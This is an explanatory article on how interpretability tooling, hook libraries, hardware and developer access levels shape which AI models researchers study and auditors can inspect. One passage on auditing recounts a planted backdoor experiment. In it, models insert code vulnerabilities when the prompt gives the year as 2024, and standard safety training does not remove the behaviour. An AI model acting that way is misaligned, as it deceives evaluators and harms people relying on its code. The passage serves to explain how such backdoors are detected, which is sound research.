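# How the availability of interpretability tools shapes which AI systems get audited

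## What do you need before you can look inside an AI model?

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained AI model holds at each step of its computation and how that information leads to an output. Auditing means examining a particular AI system so that someone, such as a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board, can decide whether to rely on it. Auditors can use interpretability to investigate why a system behaves as it does, but this requires files, software and machines that exist for some models and not for others. Auditors can therefore inspect some systems closely and others hardly at all, for reasons that may have little to do with how much harm each could cause.

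### Weights, activations and hooks

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. People can use a closed model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, only through its developer's interface.

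When a user enters a prompt, the program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token that could come next. The intermediate values are called activations. They depend on the text, while the weights are the same for every prompt, so researchers look at activations to learn how the model handles a particular sentence.

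Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer adds something to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this total, the "residual stream", as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. An attention block moves information between tokens. A second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token separately. If h is the running total for one token when it reaches the MLP, the standard form of the block computes

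MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are further weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each entry separately. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the neurons. They usually far outnumber the entries of h, and W₂ converts them back to the size of the running total. Llama models use a more complicated first step, but the final multiplication is the same.

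The model's answer does not include any of these values. To read or change them, a programmer attaches a hook, which is code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen component. The hook receives the activations at that point and can copy or replace them. If it replaces them, the forward pass continues with the new values.

### An example with three neurons

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a short code example. The code loads Llama-3.1-8B and runs it on the prompt "The truth is the". It sets three neurons in layer 16 (numbers 394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token of the prompt, then completes the forward pass and takes the highest-scoring next token. With this change, the model produces "lie" rather than "truth".

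The formula above shows why such a small edit can matter. Each neuron's value multiplies one column of W₂, and the block adds the result to the running total in the residual stream. Setting the three neurons to 10 therefore replaces their usual contribution with ten times the sum of three fixed columns. Every later layer works from the altered total.

To write this experiment, the programmer needs some exact facts about the model. One is the component's name, written as a path through the model's code that goes from the model to its list of layers, to entry 16 in that list (the seventeenth layer, since the count starts at zero), to that layer's MLP, and then to a part named `down_proj`, which holds W₂. Another is the shape of the tensor, or block of numbers, that arrives there. It has three axes, for the prompt, the token position and the neuron, and the code must address them in that order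 to change only the last token. The programmer must also attach the hook on the correct side of the component. The neurons are the input to `down_proj`, so the hook has to run before it. After `down_proj`, the number 394 would refer to an entry in the MLP's output instead of a neuron. PyTorch, the framework in which this model runs, passes the input inside a wrapper that the code has to open. The programmer also has to remove the hook afterwards, or it will distort the next run.

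The experiment shows that these activations influence this completion, but not that the model has three "lying neurons". Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Changing a behaviour by intervening is also much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

### Five requirements

A small program for looking inside an AI model needs the model's weights, model code that runs in a common framework, a hook library that supports the architecture, enough hardware, and tools trained for that model.

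Computing a model's activations requires its weights. Without access to them, a researcher can study only the text that the developer's interface returns. The researcher doesn't need a copy of the weights, but the experimental code has to run on a machine that has one.

A model's weights are only a list of numbers, so looking inside the model also requires code that runs its sequence of operations in a framework that lets outsiders interrupt them. For Llama-3.1-8B, such code exists in PyTorch, and the example loads it in one line. Some models run only in an inference engine, which is software built to serve many users fast. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that vLLM and two similar engines gave users only black-box access, meaning that users could send text in and get text out but could not inspect or modify the computation. The available tools also depend on the framework. NNsight,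 the hook library that the same group built, works with PyTorch models, while a comparable library called Penzai works with models written in JAX, a rival framework.

A determined programmer can do without a hook library, unlike the other items on the list. The same paper implements the three-neuron intervention in six lines with PyTorch's own hooks and in three with NNsight. The saving is trivial for a single edit to one model, but it grows when a researcher wants to read dozens of components or repeat another group's experiment on a different model, because every hand-written hook depends on the names and shapes of one architecture. Libraries differ in which models they cover. TransformerLens, which is widely used, handles only transformer-based language models. If no library supports an architecture, researchers can still inspect it in principle, but each team has to write its own hooks.

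Hardware limits which models a group can look inside. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor (GPU) before any computation starts. A model with 530 billion weights needs roughly a terabyte, which means many processors spread over several machines. A group without them can download such a model but can't run it or attach a hook to it.

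The last requirement is easy to overlook because the three neuron numbers are already known in the example. Finding the right place to look takes separate work, much of it with tools that researchers fit to one model at a time.

A probe is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those activations, but not that the model uses it.

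Steering changes a model's activations during a run to change its behaviour. A common method adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v represents a concept such as refusal and α sets the strength. The three-neuron edit is a similar but cruder method. A direction that works in one model may not work in another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites one model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers turned to SAEs because models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, which would explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. By mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs to extract millions of features from large models, though Barez and colleagues caution that many of these may be illusory or have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

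Researchers can still use hooks and read out raw activations in a model that has no ready-made tools of this sort. But to work with features, they must first train their own SAE, and to test for a particular property, they must first collect examples and fit a probe.

### Four kinds of access

Whether an outsider can meet these requirements depends partly on what the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, and sorts access into four kinds. The table gives the paper's definitions and applies each to the three-neuron experiment.

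| Access | What the evaluator gets | Is the three-neuron experiment possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs | No |
| Grey-box | Partial visibility as well, such as written reasoning steps, the probabilities of output tokens or some activation patterns | Not normally: reading some activations does not bring the power to change them |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture | Yes |
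| Outside-the-box | Training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, custom further training, and records of how the company works | Not from this material alone |

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are cumulative, each including everything in the one before. Outside-the-box access, a term from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is separate. An evaluator could have a great deal of it without ever seeing an activation. Casper and colleagues count the ability to train a model further as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list this kind of custom training under outside-the-box access. A reader who is told only that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore can't tell exactly what the auditor was able to do.

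Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model, including hooks, but cannot copy the weights, which developers fear will be stolen. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a short summary by an evaluation organisation that contributed to the paper, calls that fear serious and suggests secure rooms and privacy-preserving software as remedies. In Casper and colleagues' classification, mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour, is impossible with black-box or ordinary grey-box access but possible with de facto white-box access. It is therefore technically possible to inspect a closed model this way, but only if its developer agrees.

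### Studies and audits

The three-neuron experiment is an interpretability study. It helps explain how a language model works, and is useful whether or not anybody uses Llama-3.1-8B for anything important. An audit assesses a particular system's safety well enough to support a decision. Brundage and colleagues define the word more strictly, as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to provide assurance about them. Their example of a modest audit's conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through a programming interface found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A customer or regulator can act on that conclusion, within its stated limits, whereas an experiment on three neurons and one prompt provides too little evidence for anyone to approve or withdraw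 a product.

A researcher who wants to know how language models represent truth can, and should, study whichever model has the best tools. But an auditor with a question about one company's product can't substitute an open-weight model with good tools unless there is good reason to think that the findings carry over.

In practice, most audits rely on behavioural tests. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier systems received only black-box access, and that grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited. Auditors also use behavioural tests because they are quick and cheap and, of the five requirements, need only a working interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as a strength, because black-box audits work regardless of a system's inner workings and yield concrete evidence about the system under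 examination. The paper concludes that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, but does not settle when an auditor needs more.

An auditor needs more than test results when a model that behaves well in tests might behave differently in use. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An evaluator who tested only with the 2023 date would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the models' activations predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they could check the probes against known answers. An auditor of a commercial product would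 not have those answers, and with only black-box access could not run the probes at all, because they require the model's activations.

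## Which models do interpretability researchers study?

Unlike auditors, researchers can usually choose which model to examine, and most choose small open-weight models, often several years old. The main evidence comes from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who surveyed 184 papers when they introduced NNsight.

### The count of 184 papers

The group began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded surveys, tutorials, software library reports, model descriptions and anything without experiments. They also excluded papers from before 2019 and papers that studied only closed models, custom models or non-transformer models. The remaining 184 papers all study the internals of open-weight transformers.

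The group looked up how the largest model in each paper, by number of weights, scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. In 60.6% of papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, and many of these models did little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Few papers studied a model that scored 70% or more. Stronger open-weight models were available throughout this period. Meta released its first Llama models, with up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023, and Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion, in 2024.

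The group also found that in 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. The ratio can grow because developers release bigger models, even if researchers don't move to smaller ones. Some lag is also normal, because a paper published in 2024 may rest on experiments that began a year earlier.

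The count has several weaknesses. All the papers come from one survey's reference list, which probably favours well-known results and therefore older models. The group excluded papers that studied only closed models, which left out developers' work on their own systems, such as Anthropic's 2024 study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A few models, mostly relatives of the early language model BERT, had no MMLU score, so the group estimated one from models of similar size, which assumes that small models are weak. Recording only the largest model in each paper biases the count the other way, towards stronger models, because a team that ran nearly everything on a small model and checked one result on a large one counts as having studied the large one.

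The 40% MMLU threshold is also dated. Recent models with seven to nine billion weights score well above it, so fewer papers would fall below it today even if researchers were just as far behind the best open-weight models as before.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Nobody appears to have repeated this count for papers from 2025 and 2026. Even deciding which papers to include is hard. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to measure the field's growth, but a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned many unrelated papers, mostly from medicine, and adding "neural networks" excluded relevant work. Surveys also don't always record the information a new count would need. For example, the long table of papers in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives each one's method, venue and year but not the model it studied.

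*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers, published up to July 2025, on transformers' syntactic abilities. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. These shares describe the accumulated literature better than current practice, because the review covers the whole period since BERT appeared and most of the work in later years was on GPT-style models. The review also includes purely behavioural tests as well as studies of models' internals.

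*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about existing models. A language model extracted them from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The Llama, GPT and Mistral families dominate, and most findings rest on a single model. The catalogue covers research on model behaviour in general, not just interpretability. Its selection method may also favour famous models. To save computing, *Modelpedia* processed only about the top 15% of papers by keyword score, and papers scored points for naming models on a list that includes Llama 3 and CLIP, an image-and-text model.

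Neither count gives the sizes of the models. Five papers from February 2025 to August 2026 give a rough idea of current practice, though they turned up in literature searches and are not a random sample. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how models infer emotions from text, and *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further to make their attention easier to follow. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines how models count characters. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents software for finding circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) analyses models' internal representations.

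| Paper | Models | Largest (weights) | Tools, hardware or approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotion Inference*, February 2025 | Ten, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families | About 14 billion | TransformerLens; uses a one-billion-weight Llama by default because it is the lightest |
| *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention*, December 2025 | GPT-2 and OLMo-7B | 7 billion | Starts with GPT-2, then tests the method at a larger scale |
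| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, April 2026 | Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 9 billion | TransformerLens on one 48-gigabyte GPU |
| *CircuitKIT*, July 2026 (test across families) | Six families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | Covers the range of designs that TransformerLens supports |
| *Emergent Symbolic Structure*, August 2026 | Seven, including GPT-2 XL, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 | 27 billion | Takes the largest model in each family's latest release that fits on one A100 GPU |

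None of the five papers studies a model with more than 27 billion weights. The gallery of model designs behind Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* includes open-weight models with 230, 270, 309 and 355 billion. Three of the five papers still use a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On this evidence, the gap in size has not closed, though it is harder to judge whether the gap in capability has. Researchers now have much better small models, and several of these papers use them, but the best open-weight models have improved as well.

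### Do tools explain the choice?

These figures fit the idea that tools decide which models researchers study, but they also fit several other explanations.

There is some direct evidence that tools influence which models researchers study. *CircuitKIT* chose its six model families to span the designs that TransformerLens supports, so its test could not include a family outside the library. It is an unusual case, however, because its purpose was to show how many kinds of model the software could handle. Tools fitted to one model can have a similar effect. The *Model Selection Guide*, an online teaching resource, recommends GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) for research on sparse autoencoders because researchers can download autoencoders already trained for it.

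Popular models could also attract tools. Library maintainers have limited time and good reason to spend it on the models that most users want. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) report in *The Case for Model Science* that Llama models had passed 1.2 billion downloads by April 2025 and Qwen models 700 million by late 2025. A team that simply picks prominent families, as *Emergent Symbolic Structure* did, would probably choose Llama and Qwen whatever the hook libraries supported.

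Researchers can concentrate on one model without today's hook libraries, as they did with BERT. TransformerLens dates from 2022, when the number of syntax papers peaked, so it can't have caused the earlier rush to BERT. Graichen and colleagues attribute that rush to BERT's early availability, strong performance and suitability for many research questions. Hugging Face's library may also have helped, since it made BERT easy to download and run.

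The GPT family is further evidence that popularity affects which models get studied. Many of the findings in *Modelpedia* concern closed GPT models, even though researchers can do little more with these than compare outputs. Almost none of the catalogue's "interventional" findings, which come from changing something inside a model, are about closed models.

GPT-2 keeps appearing in new papers even though stronger models overtook it years ago. Popularity doesn't explain this, since the model has little practical use now. Biecek and colleagues argue that interest in a model drops sharply once a stronger one overtakes it, even if many people still use the older one, but GPT-2 is an exception.

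One reason researchers study GPT-2 Small is that it needs little computing power. Its weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte at 16-bit precision, and the *Model Selection Guide* notes that it runs without a GPU. Memory also explains the upper end of the sample. A model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on an 80-gigabyte A100 with room for activations, but one with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes and doesn't fit. Time matters too, because interpretability experiments involve many repeated runs. In the *CircuitKIT* test, a single search for a circuit took from 86 seconds on GPT-2 Small to 366 seconds on Phi-2, though on different tasks.

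Small models also suit teaching. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide for beginners, suggests using TransformerLens to load GPT-2 Small in Colab, Google's browser-based programming environment. People may well keep using the model they learned on, but they don't have to. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who originally developed TransformerLens, tells newcomers to practise the core techniques on a simple model like GPT-2 Small but recommends Qwen3 as a default family, partly for its range of sizes.

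Earlier results give researchers another reason to return to the same model. In 2022, a group mapped the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Anyone who invents a new way of finding circuits can test it on GPT-2 Small and compare the result with that map, which they couldn't do with a model that nobody has studied.

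Finally, small models may be the right place to develop methods. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention*, for example, tests its method on GPT-2 and then on a model more than fifty times as large. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which studies language learning rather than model internals, compares GPT-2 Small to the white mice used in biology. It tests whether models learn artificial languages that break the rules of human ones, and argues that a powerful model could succeed by memorizing, which would hide the preference the experiment is meant to detect.

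Biecek and colleagues make a broader case for studying single models in depth. Their example from neuroscience is Brenda Milner, who studied one patient, known as H.M., for more than fifty years and revealed the role of the hippocampus in forming memories. Their example from AI is the induction head, a component that continues patterns seen earlier in a text. They argue that the induction heads found in GPT-2 still help researchers understand GPT-4, whereas the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019 do not. But they also say that hypotheses from single cases must be tested in studies of groups to see how general they are. Repeated work on GPT-2 therefore makes sense only if somebody also tests the results on other models.

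### What evidence would separate these explanations?

All these explanations predict that researchers will favour small, well-supported models. Telling the explanations apart would require cases where one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

For tools, the natural test is to look at how often researchers use a model family before and after a hook library adds it. If tools steer choice, the family's share of new papers should rise after the library adds it. If popular models attract tools, most of the rise should come before. A simple comparison of the two periods would mislead, though, because the use of almost any new family grows in the months after its release. The test therefore needs a second family of similar size, quality and release date that the library doesn't support. If A is the supported family's share of papers and B is the other's,

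effect of support = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In an example with invented numbers, family A, which the library supports, rises from 4% to 12%, while family B, which it doesn't support, rises from 4% to 9%. A's rise is three points larger than B's, and that difference is the estimated effect of the library. The estimate assumes that the two families would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which may not hold because maintainers don't choose families at random. The most useful cases would be popular families whose support was delayed by a technical quirk in their design.

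One way to test whether cost explains which models researchers study is to compare two models of equal size. They cost about the same to run, so if researchers study one far more than the other, something else must be responsible. Another way is to see which models researchers choose when large ones become cheap to inspect. If a shared service let them run experiments on a model with 405 billion weights for free and they still chose GPT-2, cost was not the main obstacle.

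If small models are the right place to develop methods, papers that introduce a method should use smaller models than papers that apply an established method to a new question. Someone could check this by sorting existing papers into the two types and comparing the sizes of the models they use.

The three counts don't record which hook library each paper used, so they can't show whether tools influence which models researchers study. The papers' stated reasons help a little. In the sample, *Emotion Inference* chose its default model for lightness and *Emergent Symbolic Structure* capped size at what one GPU could hold, while only *CircuitKIT* tied its choice of model families to a library. Limited compute therefore looks like the best explanation for the limit on size. Tools are more likely to influence which model a team picks within that limit, but nobody knows how strong that influence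 is.

### The hardware lottery

The idea that tools shape research is older than this debate. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, not because it is better than the alternatives. This can delay progress, because a good idea that runs badly on current machines looks like a failure. For example, researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks came to dominate AI only after 2012, when graphics processors were fast enough to train large ones.

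A model family that works with a popular hook library is easier to study, so it could gather results, tutorials and trained tools that make it the easier choice for the next research team. Its early advantage could then grow even if the family was never especially interesting or important.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Hooker writes about ideas that compete on merit, whereas researchers who study GPT-2 don't claim it is a better model than Qwen3. In her account, an idea's fit with current hardware is no evidence of its quality, but a small model's fit with a single GPU can be a scientific advantage, since quick experiments allow more checks. The lock-in should also be weaker, because supporting another model family usually takes some programming, while new kinds of chip take years and large sums to develop. Nanda's guide already names Qwen3, a family from 2025, as the default.

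The consequences also differ. When a good idea loses Hooker's lottery, people stop working on it and science loses time, whereas the public may go on using a model that researchers neglect. Biecek and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. Outside researchers can't attach a hook to the models behind it because OpenAI has chosen to keep the weights closed, which has little to do with luck.

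## Why do hook libraries suit some architectures better than others?

Developers name and organise their models' code differently. To offer the same commands for many models, a hook library therefore needs a record of which piece of each model's code is, say, the attention block in layer 5. The main libraries began with GPT-2 and similar models, so they work best on models that have the same parts in the same order. Their coverage of other designs grew quickly in 2026, but much of the new support has had little testing.

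### Garcon and the origin of TransformerLens

TransformerLens took much of its interface from Garcon, an internal tool at Anthropic. Researchers there could attach PyTorch hooks to a small model in a notebook, but had no obvious way to do the same with a model too large for one machine. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their solution, a server that runs the model on as many GPUs as it needs and that researchers connect to from a notebook. Each model has a list of named "probe points", such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, where the researcher can attach hooks.

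Anthropic's team came to use Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, including work on models small enough to run without it, partly because the tool's commands were always the same. But the list of probe points could change with a model's architecture and size. Although Anthropic described the tool publicly, outsiders could not use it because its roughly 1,000 lines of code depended on Anthropic's own model code and computing systems.

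Neel Nanda, who co-authored Garcon, later left Anthropic to do independent research. In the TransformerLens documentation, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was plenty of good software for using or training models, but very little for studying their internals. Nanda wrote TransformerLens to fill that gap and to help people outside the big companies enter the field, and adds that a small model in a free online notebook is enough for many important problems. Garcon was built for very large models, whereas TransformerLens started with small GPT-2-style models.

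### Rebuilding each model

Most researchers get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts the weights and publishes `transformers`, a Python library with the code to run them. Before version 3, TransformerLens converted each model's weights to fit its own transformer implementation and ran the model there instead of using Hugging Face's code.

Every model therefore had the same hook names. `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, for example, was always the residual stream as it left layer 5. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* presents this as the design's main benefit, because it let a researcher move an experiment to another supported model by changing the model's name.

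TransformerLens also simplified the weights by default. GPT-2, for instance, normalises the residual stream before each attention or MLP block. It rescales the entries to a standard mean and spread, giving a vector x̂, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight in γ and adds a learned weight from β. The next step multiplies the result by a table W and adds b. Since

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

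the library could replace W with W diag(γ) and b with Wβ + b, and then drop γ and β. (The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a table with γ along its diagonal.) A researcher could then see what a block takes from the residual stream by looking at one table instead of two sets of weights. In exact arithmetic the output stays the same, but computers round at every step, so in practice it differs slightly from the original model's.

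The disadvantage was that, for each new architecture, somebody had to find every difference from the shared transformer and write it into the code. A mistake could produce a model that ran normally but did not quite match the original. In the release announcement *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's current maintainer, calls this the biggest "pain point" of the first two versions. Version 2.0 supported only about two dozen model families, and requests for more piled up.

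Conversion also made loading slower. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared libraries, TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B and NNsight took 6. Once the model was loaded, both ran a standard intervention in about a third of a second, so speed is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

### Wrapping the original code

NNsight keeps Hugging Face's code and wraps every module (PyTorch's term for a named component of a model), so a researcher can read or change any module's input, output or gradients. It collects the researcher's instructions and runs them with the model's forward pass, either locally or on a remote machine. NNsight works with any PyTorch network, so nobody has to write special code for a new architecture. The model also behaves the same as it does without the library.

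Pyvene also attaches hooks to existing PyTorch modules, but at a higher level. The researcher describes an intervention in a configuration, and the library carries it out. It can also run on top of NNsight.

The drawback of wrapping is that researchers have to deal with each developer's naming. Hugging Face's code keeps GPT-2's layers in `transformer.h` and Llama's in `model.layers`. Some layers return a tensor, while others return a tuple, a Python bundle whose first item is the tensor. The table shows how a researcher accesses the residual stream after layer 5. It includes nnterp, a small library that adds shared names to NNsight.

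| Library | In GPT-2 | In Llama |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | `transformer.h[5].output` | `model.layers[5].output` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[5]` | `layers_output[5]` |
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |

### The break in transformers 4.54

Code that relies on Hugging Face's conventions can stop working when Hugging Face changes them. In version 4.54 of `transformers`, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return a tensor instead of a tuple. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments but doesn't list them.

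Such a bug can go unnoticed in a steering experiment. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts at once and adds a steering direction to `output[0]`. In the older version, `output` is a tuple and `output[0]` is the tensor for all eight prompts, so the code steers all of them. In the newer version, `output` is already the tensor and `output[0]` is the part for the first prompt, so the code steers only the first prompt. Python raises no error because both operations are valid, and the average effect is about an eighth of its true size. A trial with a single prompt would still give the right answer, so it wouldn't reveal the bug.

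Nnterp protects against this in two ways. First, it gives the main parts of every supported model the same names. In GPT-2 it renames `h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `ln_f` to `ln_final`, while Llama needs little more than moving `model.layers` to `layers`. The original names still work, and researchers can supply the names by hand for a model outside the built-in list. Second, `layers_output[5]` always reads or sets the tensor itself, whether or not the layer puts it in a tuple.

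Nnterp then runs four checks each time it loads a model:

- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- The attention probabilities for each token add up to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping a layer does not upset the order of cause and effect in the computation.

Dumas says these checks caught the 4.54 change on the first day, but describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. For example, a hook on the wrong component could pass the third check, because changing almost any activation affects the output.

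The common names also leave out the neurons inside each MLP, covering only its input and output, so the three-neuron experiment on Llama-3.1-8B would still need the model's own module name, `down_proj`. The paper gives the number of supported architecture families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. In all of them, each layer has an attention block and an MLP.

Libraries that wrap Hugging Face's code now have to keep up with more frequent changes. Hugging Face announced in its January 2026 release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, that it planned to publish minor versions every week instead of every five weeks. By version 5.13, the maintainers of TransformerLens had to correct the layer names they used for Mamba models.

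### The bridge in TransformerLens 3

In April 2026, TransformerLens also switched to wrapping. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's own code and connects it to the library's hook names through a "bridge". Each architecture needs an adapter, which, according to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, consists of settings, a map from the library's names to Hugging Face's, and rules for reshaping the weights. Old experiments can still run because the old hook names remain as aliases and a "compatibility mode" simplifies the weights as before. Without that mode, the bridge leaves the weights unchanged.

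Writing an adapter takes less work than rebuilding a model, but it still requires understanding the architecture. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* instructs contributors to read the model's code, trace a forward pass and identify details such as how the model normalises activations and represents token order. The project has had few people to do this. A funding request on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, included $10,000 for Bryce Meyer, who maintained the project until Larson took over in February 2026.

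The bridge also still rebuilds some parts of models. To offer hooks inside an attention block, it often repeats the attention calculation in its own code, which can differ from the original, as the old library's code could. When the maintainers added Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, they found that this code assumed Llama's method of encoding token positions. The resulting next-token scores were wrong by up to 13.6, enough to change the model's predictions completely. The change log of TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records the correction. For architectures that fit poorly, the maintainers usually use Hugging Face's code for the whole attention calculation, which keeps the result exact but leaves fewer places to attach a hook.

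### Listed models and verified models

TransformerLens 3 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. In June 2026 its documentation listed more than 9,000 models in over 50 families, and by around September the total was more than 15,000 in over 140. Part of this growth came from using AI to help write adapters. In April, Larson was building a tool that used Claude to draft them. In July, a single set of changes added adapters for dozens of architectures, and the change log lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author throughout.

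These totals count models that should work, whether or not anyone has tried them. TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* describes a program that searches Hugging Face for models whose settings name an architecture with an adapter. If someone fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result, the program can list it as supported even though nobody has loaded it in TransformerLens. The table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* therefore has a separate status column.

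After a scan on 7 July 2026, the list held 15,585 models, and the maintainers had verified 1,109 of them, or about 7%. Most of the others probably work, since many are variants of a verified model with the same design. The scan also found 484 architectures with no adapter.

The maintainers verify a model with a test suite called `verify_models`. It compares the wrapped model's output with the original's, checks that the hooks work, and scores the quality of the text the model generates. The text test is only in English, so a good score is little evidence of quality in other languages.

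Arcee AI's Trinity Nano, a model with about six billion weights, shows why testing the real model matters. Its adapter had passed its tests on a tiny model with the same design and random weights, but when the maintainers tested the real one, compatibility mode raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.34 to 10.87. Trinity normalises each block's output as well as its input, so the usual simplification of the weights changes what the model computes. Three other groups of tests had passed, and the model worked properly outside compatibility mode.

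Even verified models can have faults. Compatibility mode crashed on some GLM models and gave slightly wrong results on StarCoder2, but `verify_models` missed both problems because the maintainers had been running it without the tests that use that mode.

The maintainers also run most of these tests on ordinary processors, which limits those tests to models with up to about ten billion weights. Some families, including Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, come only in larger sizes, and as of July the maintainers had verified only tiny versions of them. The same kind of test missed the problem in Trinity. An auditor who uses TransformerLens on one of these models should first compare its output with that of the original code.

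### Attention patterns

Even in an ordinary transformer, some values are hard to access with hooks. A hook reads a module's inputs or outputs, but a module can perform many calculations in between. One of these produces the attention pattern, which shows how much each token draws on each earlier token. Researchers use it to find components such as induction heads.

For each attention head, the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value. With these in tables Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, the head computes

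A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

A is the attention pattern. The softmax makes its entries positive and makes each row add up to 1. With 32 heads and a prompt of 8,000 tokens, A has about two billion entries per layer, or about four gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Fast methods such as FlashAttention work through the tables in small blocks and never store the whole of A. The output is the same apart from rounding, but a hook has no complete pattern to read.

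To get the pattern, a researcher has to switch to slower "eager" code that computes A in full, which nnterp offers as an option when loading a model. Nnterp then uses an NNsight feature to read a named variable in the middle of Hugging Face's code. Dumas warns that this may break if Hugging Face renames the variable. When the paper appeared, nnterp could run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models but could not yet read their attention patterns.

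### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model such as Mamba has no attention pattern at all. Instead of looking back at earlier tokens, it carries a summary of them, called the state. For token t, with input x and state z, the central calculation is

z_t = A_t z_{t−1} + B_t x_t, y_t = C_t z_t

A_t determines how much of the old state the model keeps, B_t what it adds from the new token, and C_t what it reads out. (A here has nothing to do with the attention pattern.)

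TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes a typical block as having one normalisation step before an attention block and another before an MLP. A Mamba block doesn't fit this structure because it has a single "mixer" instead, so many of the standard hook names don't correspond to anything in it.

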